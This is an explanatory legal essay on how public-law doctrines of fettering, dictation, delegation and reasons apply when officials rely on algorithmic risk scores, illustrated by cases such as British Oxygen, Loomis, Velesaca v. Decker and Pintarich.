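# Fettering of Discretion, the Duty to Give Reasons and Official Reliance on Algorithmic Risk Scores

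## Discretion, judicial review and risk scores

Public law governs how officials, public bodies and courts use their legal powers. It usually requires the holder of a power to exercise their own judgment in using it, and it often requires them to explain the result. Officials now make many such decisions after seeing a computer's output, such as a score for the chance that a prisoner will reoffend, a flag on a benefit claim or a draft from a language model. In Britain, the Public Law Project's *Public law litigation in the automated state* reports that the charity's register had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making by 2025. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes evidence on the profiling of prisoners, one of the more sensitive uses, and calls the law on AI systems "patchy and confused".

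### Powers, discretion and the reviewing court

Most government powers come from statutes, which are laws passed by a legislature. A statute gives a power to a particular holder, such as a minister, a council or a parole board. If the holder must act in a set way, it has a duty. If it may choose between outcomes, it has a discretion. Suppose a statute says, "The Board may release a prisoner if it is satisfied that detention is no longer necessary to protect the public." The word "may" gives a choice, "is satisfied" requires a judgment, and "the Board" identifies who must make them.

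Even a discretion that looks unlimited has limits. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the guide that British government lawyers write for civil servants, gives the example of a statute that lets councils dispose of their land in any manner they wish. Blackpool's council refused to consider a new tenancy for a law firm because the firm had brought injury claims against the council for its clients. In 2014 the High Court quashed the refusal because the council had used its power over land to punish the firm.

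The court in that case was carrying out judicial review, in which a court examines whether an official made a decision lawfully, not whether it was the best one. Two reasonable officials can lawfully reach opposite decisions on the same file. When a court finds a legal fault, it usually quashes the decision, so that the law treats it as never made, and sends the matter back. The official may then reach the same result again by a lawful route. The legislature gave the choice to the official, so a court that substituted its own decision would be using a power it had not been given.

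Lord Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, sets out most of the grounds on which English courts intervene. Other common-law countries have similar lists. In outline:

- Illegality: the official acted outside the legal limits of the power.
- Improper purpose: the official used the power for an end other than the one for which the legislature gave it.
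- Relevant and irrelevant considerations: the official ignored a matter that the law required them to consider, or took account of one that it excluded.
- Fettering: the official unlawfully limited their own discretion by applying a rule, policy or score without being open to exceptions.
- Delegation and dictation: the official passed the power to someone else without legal authority, or let another person or body settle the decision.
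- Insufficient inquiry: the official did not take reasonable steps to find out what they needed to know.
- Procedural unfairness: the official was biased, or did not hear from the people entitled to a say.
- Lack of reasons: the official gave no adequate reasons where the law required them.
- Irrationality: the decision fell outside the range of reasonable responses.
- Disproportionality: the official interfered with a right, usually a human right, more than the aim could justify.

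The list does not include giving too much weight to a relevant factor. The decision-maker decides how much weight each factor gets, and may give a relevant factor none, so long as the result is rational. If an official reads the whole file and then relies heavily on a risk score, that reliance alone is therefore hard to challenge. A challenge is stronger if the official never really made the decision, or if the score measured something other than what the official must assess under the statute.

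### Why sentencing judges face similar demands

The best-known ruling on risk scores comes from criminal sentencing, not administrative law. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a trial judge's reference at sentencing to a score from COMPAS, a proprietary risk and needs assessment tool. A sentencing judge is a member of a court, not an administrator. The judge hears the defendant in person and passes a sentence that a higher court examines on appeal.

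The Wisconsin court decided the case on constitutional due process, the guarantee of fair treatment before the state takes away a person's liberty, and on Wisconsin's law of sentencing discretion. It did not apply the administrative law doctrine of fettering. It remarked that the due process protections at sentencing may not apply to many routine decisions inside the corrections system, where COMPAS began. The ruling therefore does not automatically apply to a parole board or a housing officer, especially in another country.

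Nearly all of Wisconsin's requirements for sentencing nonetheless match the administrative law requirements listed above. An appeal court will overturn a sentence if the trial judge did not explain the reasoning behind it, departed from the facts in the record, or relied on irrelevant or improper factors. Defendants also have a right to an individualized sentence.

The two settings are alike for two reasons. First, because cases differ, the legislature has trusted a particular person to decide each one instead of fixing the outcome in advance. That person must therefore use their own judgment and consider the individual. Second, the reviewing court does not normally decide the matter afresh. It has to examine how the decision-maker reached the answer, which is difficult without stated reasons. The requirement to give reasons is stricter in Wisconsin, where a judge must explain every sentence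 imposed, than under English law, which places no general duty on public bodies to give them.

Sentencing and administrative decisions also differ in how much of the question a risk score could answer. A sentence serves several purposes, and an estimate of future risk has little bearing on some of them, including retribution and deterrence. Some administrative powers are narrower. If a parole board's only question is whether release would endanger the public, a risk score comes much closer to answering it, and the board will be more tempted to adopt the score as its decision.

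### How developers make a risk score, and how to read one

A risk score is a number or band that ranks a person by the estimated chance of an event, such as rearrest, using data on other people. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, compares the method to car insurance in its *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012). An insurer observes which kinds of driver have the most accidents and sets each customer's premium accordingly.

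The developer chooses an outcome and a period, and collects records on people whose outcome is already known. Statistical analysis then shows which recorded facts correlate with the outcome, and how strongly. *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study* (Lansing, 2012) lists six inputs for New York's probation version of COMPAS: age at first arrest, age at assessment, arrests per year since the first arrest, and scales for criminal involvement, substance abuse and problems with education or work. An equation combines them into a raw score. The developer ranks a reference group, called a "norm group", by raw score and divides the ranking into ten bands of roughly equal size. Each new person then gets the number of the band into which their raw score falls.

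Suppose a prisoner comes before a parole board with a risk score of 8 out of 10. To create the scale, the developer ranked a reference group of 1,000 people by risk and divided them into ten bands of 100, with band 10 the riskiest. The prisoner's score corresponds to band 8. Over the two years after the ranking, the police rearrested 55 of the 100 people in that band.

A score of 8 out of 10 means that the prisoner's raw score is higher than those of about 70% of the reference group. It does not mean an 80% chance of rearrest. Among people who scored in the same band, 55% were rearrested within two years, so 55% would be a sensible estimate if the board knew nothing else about the prisoner. But the score does not show whether this prisoner resembles those who were rearrested or those who were not. If the board refused release to everyone in band 8, 45 of every 100 people it kept in prison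 would not have been rearrested in that period.

The label "high risk" can fit real figures even less well than the invented ones. Lansing followed 16,303 people on probation in New York State and found that 42.6% of those with a score of 8 were rearrested within two years. The rate was 9.1% in the lowest band, 64.1% in the highest and 34.0% overall, so the ranking was informative. But scores of 8, 9 and 10 all count as "high risk", and most people who scored 8 were not rearrested within the two years.

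The meaning of a risk score also depends on the event it predicts. In the New York study, that event was any new arrest for a felony or a misdemeanor serious enough for fingerprinting. This measure includes arrests that do not lead to conviction, counts shoplifting and armed robbery alike, and omits crimes that never led to an arrest. A general score of this kind also does not show what difference supervision or treatment would make, which may be what a board wants to know.

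A score also depends on the reference group, so a change of group can move a person from one band to another even though nothing about the person has changed. The COMPAS guide warns that if the group consists of highly violent offenders, a low score on the violence scale need not mean a low risk of violence. The software offered agencies eight groups, divided by sex and by whether people were in prison or on parole, in jail, on probation, or in a mixture of these. *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report on Wisconsin's corrections department, records that the department had been interpreting two different sets of assessments against one composite group, and sets out to find a better comparison.

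Finally, the rate for a band is an average over people who differ in ways an official can often see. Lansing found that the New York scale substantially overestimated rearrest among people from their mid-forties onward. An official who knew this had good reason to treat a fifty-year-old's risk as lower than the score indicated.

### Three kinds of system and four roles for an output

Scores like these come from points-based actuarial tools. People choose the factors and use statistics to set the weights, and anyone with the formula could calculate a score by hand. COMPAS is built the same way, although its owner has kept the weights secret.

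Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, contrasts systems in which programmers write every "if–then" rule with machine learning, in which an algorithm builds a mathematical model from the data. The model may find patterns that no one thought to look for, but, as Sales explains, its results do not show how much each variable contributed. An official explaining an outcome to the person affected may therefore have no list of factors to give, even with full access to the code.

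Language models, the third kind, generate text piece by piece from patterns in a very large body of writing. They may produce a summary of a file, a recommendation or a complete draft decision. Other people's use of these models already affects public bodies. *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Boughey 2026) notes that the models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. A language model will supply a risk figure on request, but unless someone has tested such figures against outcomes, they do not show how many people out of 100 in a given band will have the predicted outcome. A model can also produce text that reads like an official's reasons before any official has reasoned about the case.

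Any of these systems can play any of four roles in a decision. Its output may be the sole basis, so that a score above some threshold leads to a refusal without anyone considering the case. It may be the default, which the official follows unless there is reason to depart from it, which is called an override. New York's probation software worked this way. It combined a recidivism score and a violence score into a recommended level of supervision, and marked some cases for a possible override to the highest level. The output may also be one factor that the official weighs along with others. Or it may confirm a view the official has already formed from the file, which is how the trial judge in *Loomis* later described the score's role in that case.

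The roles are easier to define than to observe. The law may treat officials very differently depending on whether they treat the score as a default, weigh it or merely check it, but all of them can sign the same sentence, "I have considered the risk assessment together with all the circumstances of the case."

Since 5 February 2026, UK data protection law has provided specific safeguards, including a right to obtain human intervention, for significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards do not extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. Meaningful human involvement means review by a person with the authority, competence and information to change the result. Anyone contesting such a decision must rely largely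 on the general law of judicial review, which courts developed for human officials. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) lists among the fundamental unanswered questions whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to discharge a particular statutory function.

Suppose the parole board refuses release and writes in its decision, "the system recommended it." The statute required the board to decide whether it was satisfied about this prisoner, and the prisoner wants to know why someone with a score of 8 should stay in prison when 45 in every 100 people with that score would not have been rearrested. The board's statement may truthfully explain where the answer came from, but can it be a lawful reason for the decision?

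## Fettering: when a rule or score closes the official's mind

A parole board that refuses release because "the system recommended it" may have fettered its discretion. An official fetters a discretion by treating a rule, policy or score as settling cases in advance, so that nothing the person affected could say would change the result. This can happen even when the official wrote the rule. If someone else settles the decision, the fault is dictation, as in the *Lavender* case of 1970, where one minister left the outcome to another. English judges developed the test for fettering in cases about a wharf and gas cylinders, and the test allows more rigidity than the word "fettering" suggests.

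### From Kynoch to British Oxygen

In *R v Port of London Authority, ex parte Kynoch* (1919), a company that owned land beside the Thames asked the port authority for permission to build a deep-water wharf. The authority refused because Parliament had given the authority itself the duty of providing such facilities. The Court of Appeal upheld the refusal because the authority had first considered the application fully on its merits. Lord Justice Bankes said that a body may adopt a policy for legitimate reasons, tell applicants what it is, hear them, and refuse unless a case is exceptional. But he said it may not adopt a rule against hearing any application of a certain kind, whoever makes it.

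Half a century later the House of Lords, in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), applied this distinction to a numerical threshold. The Industrial Development Act 1966 provided that the Board of Trade "may" make grants towards new industrial plant, normally at 20% of the cost. The Board decided to pay nothing on any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen delivered gas in metal cylinders that cost about £20 each, and it had spent over £4 million on them in three years. At the normal rate, grants on them would have exceeded £800,000. The company argued that the Board could not limit its own discretion in this way.

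The company lost on that point. Lord Reid, with whom three of the other four judges agreed, saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. He reasoned that a ministry that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly develop a policy precise enough to count as a rule. In his view, it may apply that rule provided it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". Listening did not require an oral hearing, and it was enough that officials had carefully considered all of the company's arguments.

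The test is whether the official is willing to depart from the rule, so even a very precise rule can pass it. But the 1966 Act gave no guidance on who should get a grant, and Reid thought the minister could exclude whole kinds of expenditure. A board that must be satisfied about a particular prisoner has less room to decide by category. Reid himself warned that discretions vary enormously and that Bankes's words would not apply literally to every case.

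Viscount Dilhorne agreed with the result but was uneasy about the duty to listen. He thought it "somewhat pointless" for officials to consider applications that their own policy bound them to reject, although applicants could still ask for a change of policy. The difficulty remains, because an official can listen to every applicant without ever changing a decision.

### The case for consistent policy

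Since *British Oxygen*, judges have also protected people from officials who ignore their own policies. In *Lumba* (2011), the Home Office had a published policy that favoured releasing foreign prisoners at the end of their sentences, but its officials followed an unpublished practice of detaining nearly all of them. The UK Supreme Court held the detention unlawful. In *Mandalia* (2015), officials refused a student's visa application because his bank statements covered too few days. The student won because internal instructions told caseworkers to ask for missing evidence before refusing, and nobody had asked.

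Sales treats *Lumba* as part of a growing acceptance that a consistently applied policy, with exceptions for unusual cases, makes government better and more predictable. *Mandalia* goes further and, in some circumstances, gives a person the right to have an application decided under the policy the state has adopted. Equal treatment is still only a generally desirable aim in English law, and unequal treatment does not by itself make a decision unlawful. But a prisoner with a score of 2 could use these cases against a board that had published a policy of releasing low scorers and then refused release without good reason.

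Sales sees consistency as a real benefit of automation. No caseworker in a large immigration or benefits office can check a decision against all the earlier ones, and people sometimes decide on a whim without knowing it. A computer system can apply the same criteria every time, although it will repeat any bias in its design or data just as reliably. Under the older case law, however, an authority may not pursue consistency "at the expense of the merits of individual cases".

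A lawful policy might read: "The Board will not normally release a prisoner with a score of 8 or more. It will consider any reason for treating a case differently, including matters that the score leaves out." The second sentence matters more than the word "normally" because it leaves the exceptions open. A policy with a closed list of exceptions would still be a fixed rule. The board must also publish the policy, and the members who read a prisoner's submissions must have the power to act on them.

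### Whether a score can fetter

The argument that a score can fetter an official's discretion has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The statute requires the official to attend to the individual case.
2. The model calculates its output from a fixed set of inputs.
3. The official follows the output.
4. So the official never weighs relevant matters that lie outside those inputs.

The first premise is true of only some powers. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (McCann, 2023) gives the examples of British Columbia's lottery for moose hunting and its basic car insurance tariff, which front-line staff must apply as written. Staff have no discretion to fetter in these cases, so a computer could do the work. By contrast, Sales thinks that deciding whether someone is "of good character" or a "danger to the community" calls for an evaluative judgment that AI, as of late 2025, was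 not well suited to make.

Many powers fall between these extremes. Cobbe's *Administrative law and the machines of government* (2019) examines how English administrative law would apply to machine learning, and Sales relies on it to describe this middle ground. Courts may find automated systems inappropriate where officials will probably need to decide case by case and the algorithm is not sensitive enough, or where a general policy works for most people but some will need an exception.

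The second premise is true of actuarial scores. New York's probation scale had six inputs, so a stroke last month would not change a person's score. But the £25 rule in *British Oxygen* had only one input, the price, and the company still lost, so fixed inputs alone are not enough to fetter a discretion. A model with hundreds of inputs responds to more of a person's circumstances than most written policies do, and a language model that processes the whole file has no fixed list of factors.

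Part of the premise survives. Marion Oswald argued in a 2018 article on algorithm-assisted decisions, and Sales accepts, that someone may always raise a relevant circumstance the algorithm was not trained on, and that the official must not refuse to consider it. Oswald's analysis also suggests questions for a court to ask about the official's use of a score. Did the official consider whether the inputs had a justifiable link to the purpose of the decision, and how accurate the system was in live use? How much did matters outside the model count in this case, and how uncertain was any causal link between the inputs and the prediction? An official who cannot say how much matters outside the model counted has probably not looked beyond the score.

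McCann makes the stronger claim that an algorithm never itself exercises discretion. Its outputs may vary, even unpredictably, but the variation comes from boundaries the designers set beforehand or from randomness. Discretion in public law is a process of reasoning in which someone takes responsibility for applying the law to the person concerned. On this view, a system would not be exercising discretion even if nobody could tell its decisions from a good official's. This conclusion follows from defining discretion as a human process, so it will not persuade a reader who cares only about results. But it fits the law of fettering, which concerns what the holder of the power did, not whether the outcome was good.

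McCann argues that discretion lies with the people who decide to use an algorithm, choose it, design it, enter the data and interpret the output. The tool changes how these people relate to each other and to the public. A caseworker who once read the whole application may now receive a compressed version of it, while designers who have made policy choices, often without noticing, never meet the people affected. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* describes a related scholarly view that discretion may shift from front-line officials to system designers, who exercise it by configuring the system. A court that examines only the official's final approval could therefore miss the point at which someone removed the choice.

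The third premise is the weakest as it stands. An official who follows a score may have read the rest of the file and agreed with the score. McCann imagines an animal charity that uses an algorithm to recommend whether to approve people who want to adopt a dog. An employee looks at the parts of the form that the algorithm has highlighted, reads the rest for any reason to depart from the recommendation, finds none and follows it. The employee has exercised discretion. For the argument to work, the premise must be that the official would follow the score whatever else was in the file.

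Working conditions can make that stronger premise true. McCann argues that if managers set daily case targets that staff can meet only with the tool, they may push staff into deciding against their own opinions or never forming any. Applicants have made similar complaints in the Canadian courts about Chinook, software that immigration officers use to process applications in bulk. Sales warns of "judgmental atrophy" and wants public bodies to work out when officials should override a system's forecasts.

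His conditions for lawful use address the same danger. Where the law gives someone a discretion, adopting a system that this person does not oversee may be unlawful, and AI may have to remain an aid, for example by flagging cases for closer attention. Use could be lawful if the decision-maker can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. Sales proposed these conditions in a lecture, so they do not bind any court, but they are a reasonable application of *British Oxygen* to software.

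A score may fetter discretion more easily than a written rule, because the duty to listen is of little use to someone who does not know what to answer. The Board of Trade told British Oxygen about the £25 limit in a letter, so the company could argue against it. A prisoner who has not seen the score, or does not know its inputs, cannot point out what it omits. A board might therefore never hear "something new", even if it is sincerely willing to listen.

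### One parole rule in four versions

Suppose the prisoner with a score of 8 had a severe stroke after the assessment and can no longer walk unaided. The score takes no account of health. The board's statutory power is unchanged. The board also has a rule about high scores, and whether that rule is lawful depends on how it works.

In the first version, 8 is an absolute cut-off. A clerk sends a refusal to everyone who scores 8 or above, and no board member opens the file. This is unlawful because the board has resolved not to hear a whole class of cases, which Bankes said a body may not do. That remains true even if the score is accurate and the board chose the threshold carefully. Only the legislature could make the cut-off lawful, by writing it into the statute and so removing the discretion.

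The second version makes refusal the default for high scorers, but the panel reads each file and is free to override the default. It discusses the medical report and decides whether the prisoner is still dangerous. This is lawful under *British Oxygen*, even if the panel then refuses. American law also leaves room for this approach. *Velesaca v. Decker* (Hellerstein, 2020) cites a Supreme Court ruling that a duty to decide individually does not rule out "reasonable presumptions and generic rules". The panel could still go wrong by giving the default so much weight that it forgot the statutory question, which is whether the panel is satisfied about this prisoner.

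The third version allows the panel to override the score only if a supervisor approves. Its legality depends on who has the power to decide. If the statute gives the decision to the board as a whole, the board can probably ask a senior member to check unusual cases, as long as that person also considers the medical evidence. If the statute gives it to the panel, the panel loses the final say, because a supervisor who has not heard the case can block a release that the panel thinks right. The Supreme Court of Canada objected to a similar practice in *Tremblay*, which McCann discusses. A tribunal routinely referred draft decisions to a meeting of all its members, and the court held that this involved people who were not responsible for deciding the case.

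Requiring officials to justify departures from a score to a supervisor may change outcomes even if the supervisor always approves, because departing from the score takes more work than following it. The Home Office built this imbalance into a tool that it used to sort visa applications until 2020. According to Daly's *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice*, an officer who wanted to approve an application with a red rating had to justify the approval to someone more senior. About 99.5% of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59% of red ones. A red rating was therefore not an absolute bar, but the gap does not show how much the ratings influenced officers, since red applications may have been weaker to begin with. The Home Office withdrew the tool when faced with a legal challenge alleging discrimination and irrationality, and no court ruled on whether the tool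 fettered discretion.

In the fourth version, the board's written policy is the same as in the second, but no panel has ever used the override. The practice may be unlawful even though the wording is lawful. In *ex parte Collymore* (1995), one of the English cases that Cobbe cites, the High Court found that a council had applied its policy on student grants too rigidly, even though the policy allowed for exceptions. Hellerstein lists American cases in which courts looked at how an agency had applied its policy, not just how the agency described it. In one, the federal communications regulator had used a schedule of fines in over 300 cases and claimed to have departed from it in only 8. The court treated the schedule as binding. That dispute was about whether the regulator should have consulted the public before adopting the schedule, but the same kind of evidence could also support a claim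 of fettering.

An unused override is stronger evidence of fettering when the board has decided more cases. Suppose one high-scoring prisoner in 20 has a circumstance strong enough to justify release. In 20 cases, the board would have a 36% chance of meeting no such prisoner, so a record without overrides would show very little. In 300 cases, the chance would be about one in five million. The board might reply that such prisoners are much rarer than one in 20, and it could be right. It would then need to produce files showing that its members had considered the arguments for release and explained why they were insufficient.

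### Velesaca v. Decker

A federal court in New York has heard a real dispute similar to the fourth version. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people whom the government wants to deport. Under the law, the government "may" keep many of them detained or "may" release them while their cases go on. An officer can release someone who shows that they pose no danger and are likely to attend future hearings.

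In 2013 ICE began using a risk assessment tool for these decisions. According to the complaint in *Velesaca v. Decker*, the tool could produce four results: release on a promise to appear, release on payment of a bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond recommendation in about 2015 and the release recommendation in mid-2017, which left detention as the only substantive recommendation. Lawyers for the detainees later said that the 2017 changes also caused the tool to classify significantly more people as risks (NYCLU, 2020).

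The New York Civil Liberties Union had obtained ICE's data through a freedom of information request and a lawsuit. David Hausman, a political scientist who analysed the figures for the detainees, compared decisions by the New York office before and after 6 June 2017:

| | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases: released | 16% | under 2% |
| All cases: bond set | 13% | under 0.1% |
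| Low-risk cases: released or bond set | 47% (409 of 874) | 4% (12 of 322) |
| Low-risk cases: detained without bond | 53% (465 of 874) | 96% (310 of 322) |

The low-risk figures matter most because, after the change, the office detained nearly everyone whom ICE's own tool rated as unlikely to flee and not dangerous.

ICE denied having a policy of refusing release to everyone, and did not claim that such a policy would be lawful. It said that a supervisor made the final decision in each case after using the tool. It also pointed out that officers had been departing from the tool's recommendations more often, and that most of the people it arrested in 2019 had convictions or pending charges. Judge Alvin Hellerstein replied that none of this explained the abrupt change in mid-2017. He found that the detainees were likely to prove that ICE had a "No-Release Policy". On 31 March 2020 he ordered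 the office not to apply any practice stricter than those it had used before 6 June 2017, and he gave full reasons in May.

The ruling was preliminary, and it rested on immigration and administrative statutes and on the rule that agencies must follow their own regulations. The judge did not use the word "fettering" or find that officers had deferred too much to a computer, and ICE's evidence that officers increasingly departed from the tool suggests they had not. The ruling is still relevant to fettering because the court looked at whether anyone was really choosing, even though a human signed every decision. The altered software also supports McCann's account, because someone at ICE exercised discretion by deleting an option long before any officer met the person under arrest.

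The order proved hard to enforce. ICE appealed in July 2020 and withdrew the appeal in October, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker* records. In December the detainees' lawyers told the court that ICE was still using the tool as altered in 2017, and that ICE's witness could not identify any substantive change in practice. A 2022 settlement required officers to consider release in every covered case and to document their assessment of each person, as The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* explains.

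The settlement did not dictate the outcome of any case, so ICE could fill in the new forms and go on detaining people. From March 2022 to February 2025, the office released 0.8% of people and set a bond for 0.4%, Newsday reported. In 2025 Hellerstein found ICE had made no meaningful changes and was breaching the settlement. He ordered ICE to agree on a compliance plan with the detainees' lawyers and extended the court's monitoring by one day for each day the breach continued.

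## Taking advice and handing over the decision

A parole board can fetter its discretion without any outside involvement, by binding itself to a rule about high scores. Even without such a rule, it may fail to make its own decision if its members believe they must follow the corrections department's risk assessment, and refuse release whenever the department advises it. This is dictation, because the department settles a decision that the law gives to the board. If the board stops considering cases and lets the department's staff issue the refusals, it has delegated its power, which it may do only if the law allows it.

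### When someone else settles the matter

The faults can overlap, as they did in *H Lavender & Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970). A company appealed to the housing minister for planning permission to dig sand and gravel from good farmland in Surrey. The minister's policy was to refuse such requests unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister dismissed the appeal.

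Mr Justice Willis quashed the decision. The housing minister was free to consult the agriculture minister and to give the loss of farmland great weight. But his policy gave his colleague a veto, and Parliament had not given the agriculture minister any power over planning appeals. The company could easily prove this from the decision letter, in which the housing minister wrote that he was refusing permission because his colleague maintained the objection. A parole board that writes "the system recommended it" provides similar evidence that it handed over its decision.

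In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), Middlesex County Council had licensed cinemas on condition that they showed no film without a certificate from the British Board of Film Censors, a private body set up by the film industry. The court held the condition invalid because it handed the council's decision to a body with no legal authority to make it. Four years later, in *Mills v London County Council*, the court upheld a similar condition that made the censors' view the default, because the council had kept the power to allow films they had not passed.

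In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the national board was legally allowed to pass its disciplinary powers to local boards. The London board then let its port manager suspend dockers in a dispute over unloading sugar. The Court of Appeal held the suspensions invalid because nothing in the scheme allowed the local board to pass the power on again. Lord Justice Denning added that a body can often delegate administrative functions but rarely judicial ones, such as punishing a worker.

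These cases do not fit a risk score exactly, since a score is not a person or a body. But people choose the reference group and decide where "high risk" begins. If the parole board studies the scale and sets its own threshold, the danger is fettering. If it refuses release to everyone whom a private company's software labels "high risk", the company has in effect drawn the line between release and detention, much as the censors drew the line between films. A prisoner challenging the refusal would therefore want to know who set the threshold and whether the board understood it.

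### Civil servants, outsiders and software

In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal held that the decision of an authorised official in a minister's department is legally the minister's own. A food company had challenged the wartime requisition of its factory because a civil servant had made the decision. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have far too many powers to exercise each one themselves. He considered the arrangement constitutionally acceptable because the minister answers to Parliament for the official's work, and would have to answer for giving an important matter to someone too junior.

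Under the *Carltona* principle, an official acts as the minister rather than under a delegated power. The principle developed for ministers and their departments, so an independent parole board cannot assume that it applies to the board's own staff.

A minister also cannot assume that it applies to software. Sales points out that a statute that lets authorised officials act for a minister, or allows delegation to a human decision-maker, does not automatically let an automated system make the decision. He advises officials considering automation to ask first whether there is legal power to make decisions in this way. The question matters most when no person takes part in individual cases, even if someone supervises the system as a whole.

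There is a respectable case for extending *Carltona* to computer systems, because a minister can answer to Parliament for a defective system as well as for a careless civil servant, and a department can test software more thoroughly than it can test a new recruit. But Lord Greene was describing how departments already worked, and Parliament could be taken to have known this when it gave ministers their powers. Sales notes that legislators have very often not considered automated decisions, even in modern statutes. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows computers to decide social security claims and requires an officer to be responsible for the computer's operation. This suggests that the UK Parliament did not want to rely on *Carltona* alone, although the drafters may only have been cautious.

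American federal law mainly distinguishes delegation to an agency's own staff from delegation to outsiders. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a statute required the Federal Communications Commission to decide which parts of their networks the established telephone companies must lease to competitors. The commission left important parts of that decision to state regulators, which a federal appeals court held unlawful. The court presumed that an agency may delegate to its subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but needs authorisation from Congress to delegate to outsiders. Responsibility stays clear when a subordinate decides, whereas an agency and an outside body can blame each other.

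The commission could still have asked the state regulators to gather facts or give advice, as long as it made the final decision itself. The court warned that an agency may not rubber-stamp someone else's decision and call it advice. On this approach, a federal agency may consult a vendor's risk score even if the statute does not mention scores. But it may not treat the score as final, and it may be doing so even when an official signs the decision.

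### Pintarich and the unread letter

Software also makes it easier for an agency to send what looks like a decision when nobody has made one. The Federal Court of Australia considered such a letter in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office billed him for A$1.16 million, of which about $821,000 was tax and $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest, which the tax commissioner had discretion to do. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer who had authority to grant it in full but wrongly believed he needed a senior colleague's approval to cancel more than $75,000.

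The two men spoke by telephone in early December. According to Celantano's note, he asked Pintarich to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered being told that if he paid by February, it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing to show his bank.

Celantano typed some details into a computer template, one of hundreds that the office used. The system generated a letter and sent it out before he had read it. In the letter, dated 8 December, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this "payout figure" as including interest up to that date. Celantano could not later explain how the sentence about interest got into the letter.

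Pintarich relied on the letter to borrow the money and paid on the last day. In May 2015 the office refused to cancel most of the interest and demanded about $345,000 more. In August it told him it had sent the December letter in error, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel part of the interest. Pintarich asked the court to quash the 2016 decision. He argued that the office had already used its power in December 2014 by cancelling nearly all the interest, so it had nothing left to decide.

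All three appeal judges thought Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one, but he lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. The letter was an outward act, but neither Celantano nor anyone else had reached a conclusion about the interest. Celantano had decided to give Pintarich more time to pay, but the majority treated this as a separate matter.

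The majority took the two elements from a refugee tribunal case about when a decision became final. Nobody in that case doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the decision. The judges acknowledged that their result might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable, but they considered the facts unusual and unlikely to recur often. They also refused to let Pintarich argue that the letter was a binding contract, or that it would be unjust for the office to go back on it, because he had not raised these points at trial.

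Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had authority over the request, was doing his ordinary job and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs it unread. Kerr thought such an official had made a decision, even if it was the wrong one. A court order likewise remains a decision when its wording does not express what the judge intended, although there are procedures for correcting it.

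Kerr also thought that the legal concept of a decision "cannot be static", because departments already used automated systems to decide cases in bulk. He doubted that such mistakes would be rare, and he worried about the bank, which had lent money relying on the letter and was not a party to the case.

Kerr's view is more attractive on the facts. If Celantano had read and approved the letter, the tax office would have found it much harder to disown, so the majority's test left the office better off because its officer had been careless. Kerr's approach would not necessarily have bound the office to every error. As Kerr pointed out, the office could have argued that the letter was an invalid decision, which an agency may in some circumstances make again, but it chose not to.

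The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called this a missed opportunity and warned that people would lose trust in government if officials could retract computer-generated letters. When a senator raised the case at a parliamentary hearing, a senior tax official promised steps to make the office's automated letters reliable. Huggins later argued in *Addressing Disconnection* that if a decision requires human thought, more of agencies' work will fall outside judicial review as they automate it.

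That fear overstates what the judgment decided. The majority said that cases about which decisions a court can review gave little help with the question before it, and accepted that the two elements might not apply to every issue. If a computer sent a parole refusal that no board member had considered, the majority's reasoning might even help the prisoner, because the board would not yet have decided the case and the prisoner could ask a court to order it to do so. The reasoning poses the greatest risk to people who, like Pintarich, rely on good news from a computer.

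*Pintarich* is less useful for challenging an official who merely agrees with a machine. The majority required the official to reach a conclusion but did not say how much thought must go into it. A board member who clicks "approve" on a recommendation to refuse has probably reached a conclusion in this sense. The prisoner would instead have to show that the member treated the recommendation as binding, which is a claim of dictation.

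### Australian legislation since Pintarich

Australian statutes often deal with the lack of human thought in an automated decision by treating the computer's decision as a person's. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the federal government's bills, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. It also tells them that the statute must nominate someone, by position or title, who is ultimately responsible. The usual clause provides that this person is taken to have made the decision. This makes clear who must answer for the result, but that person may know nothing about the case.

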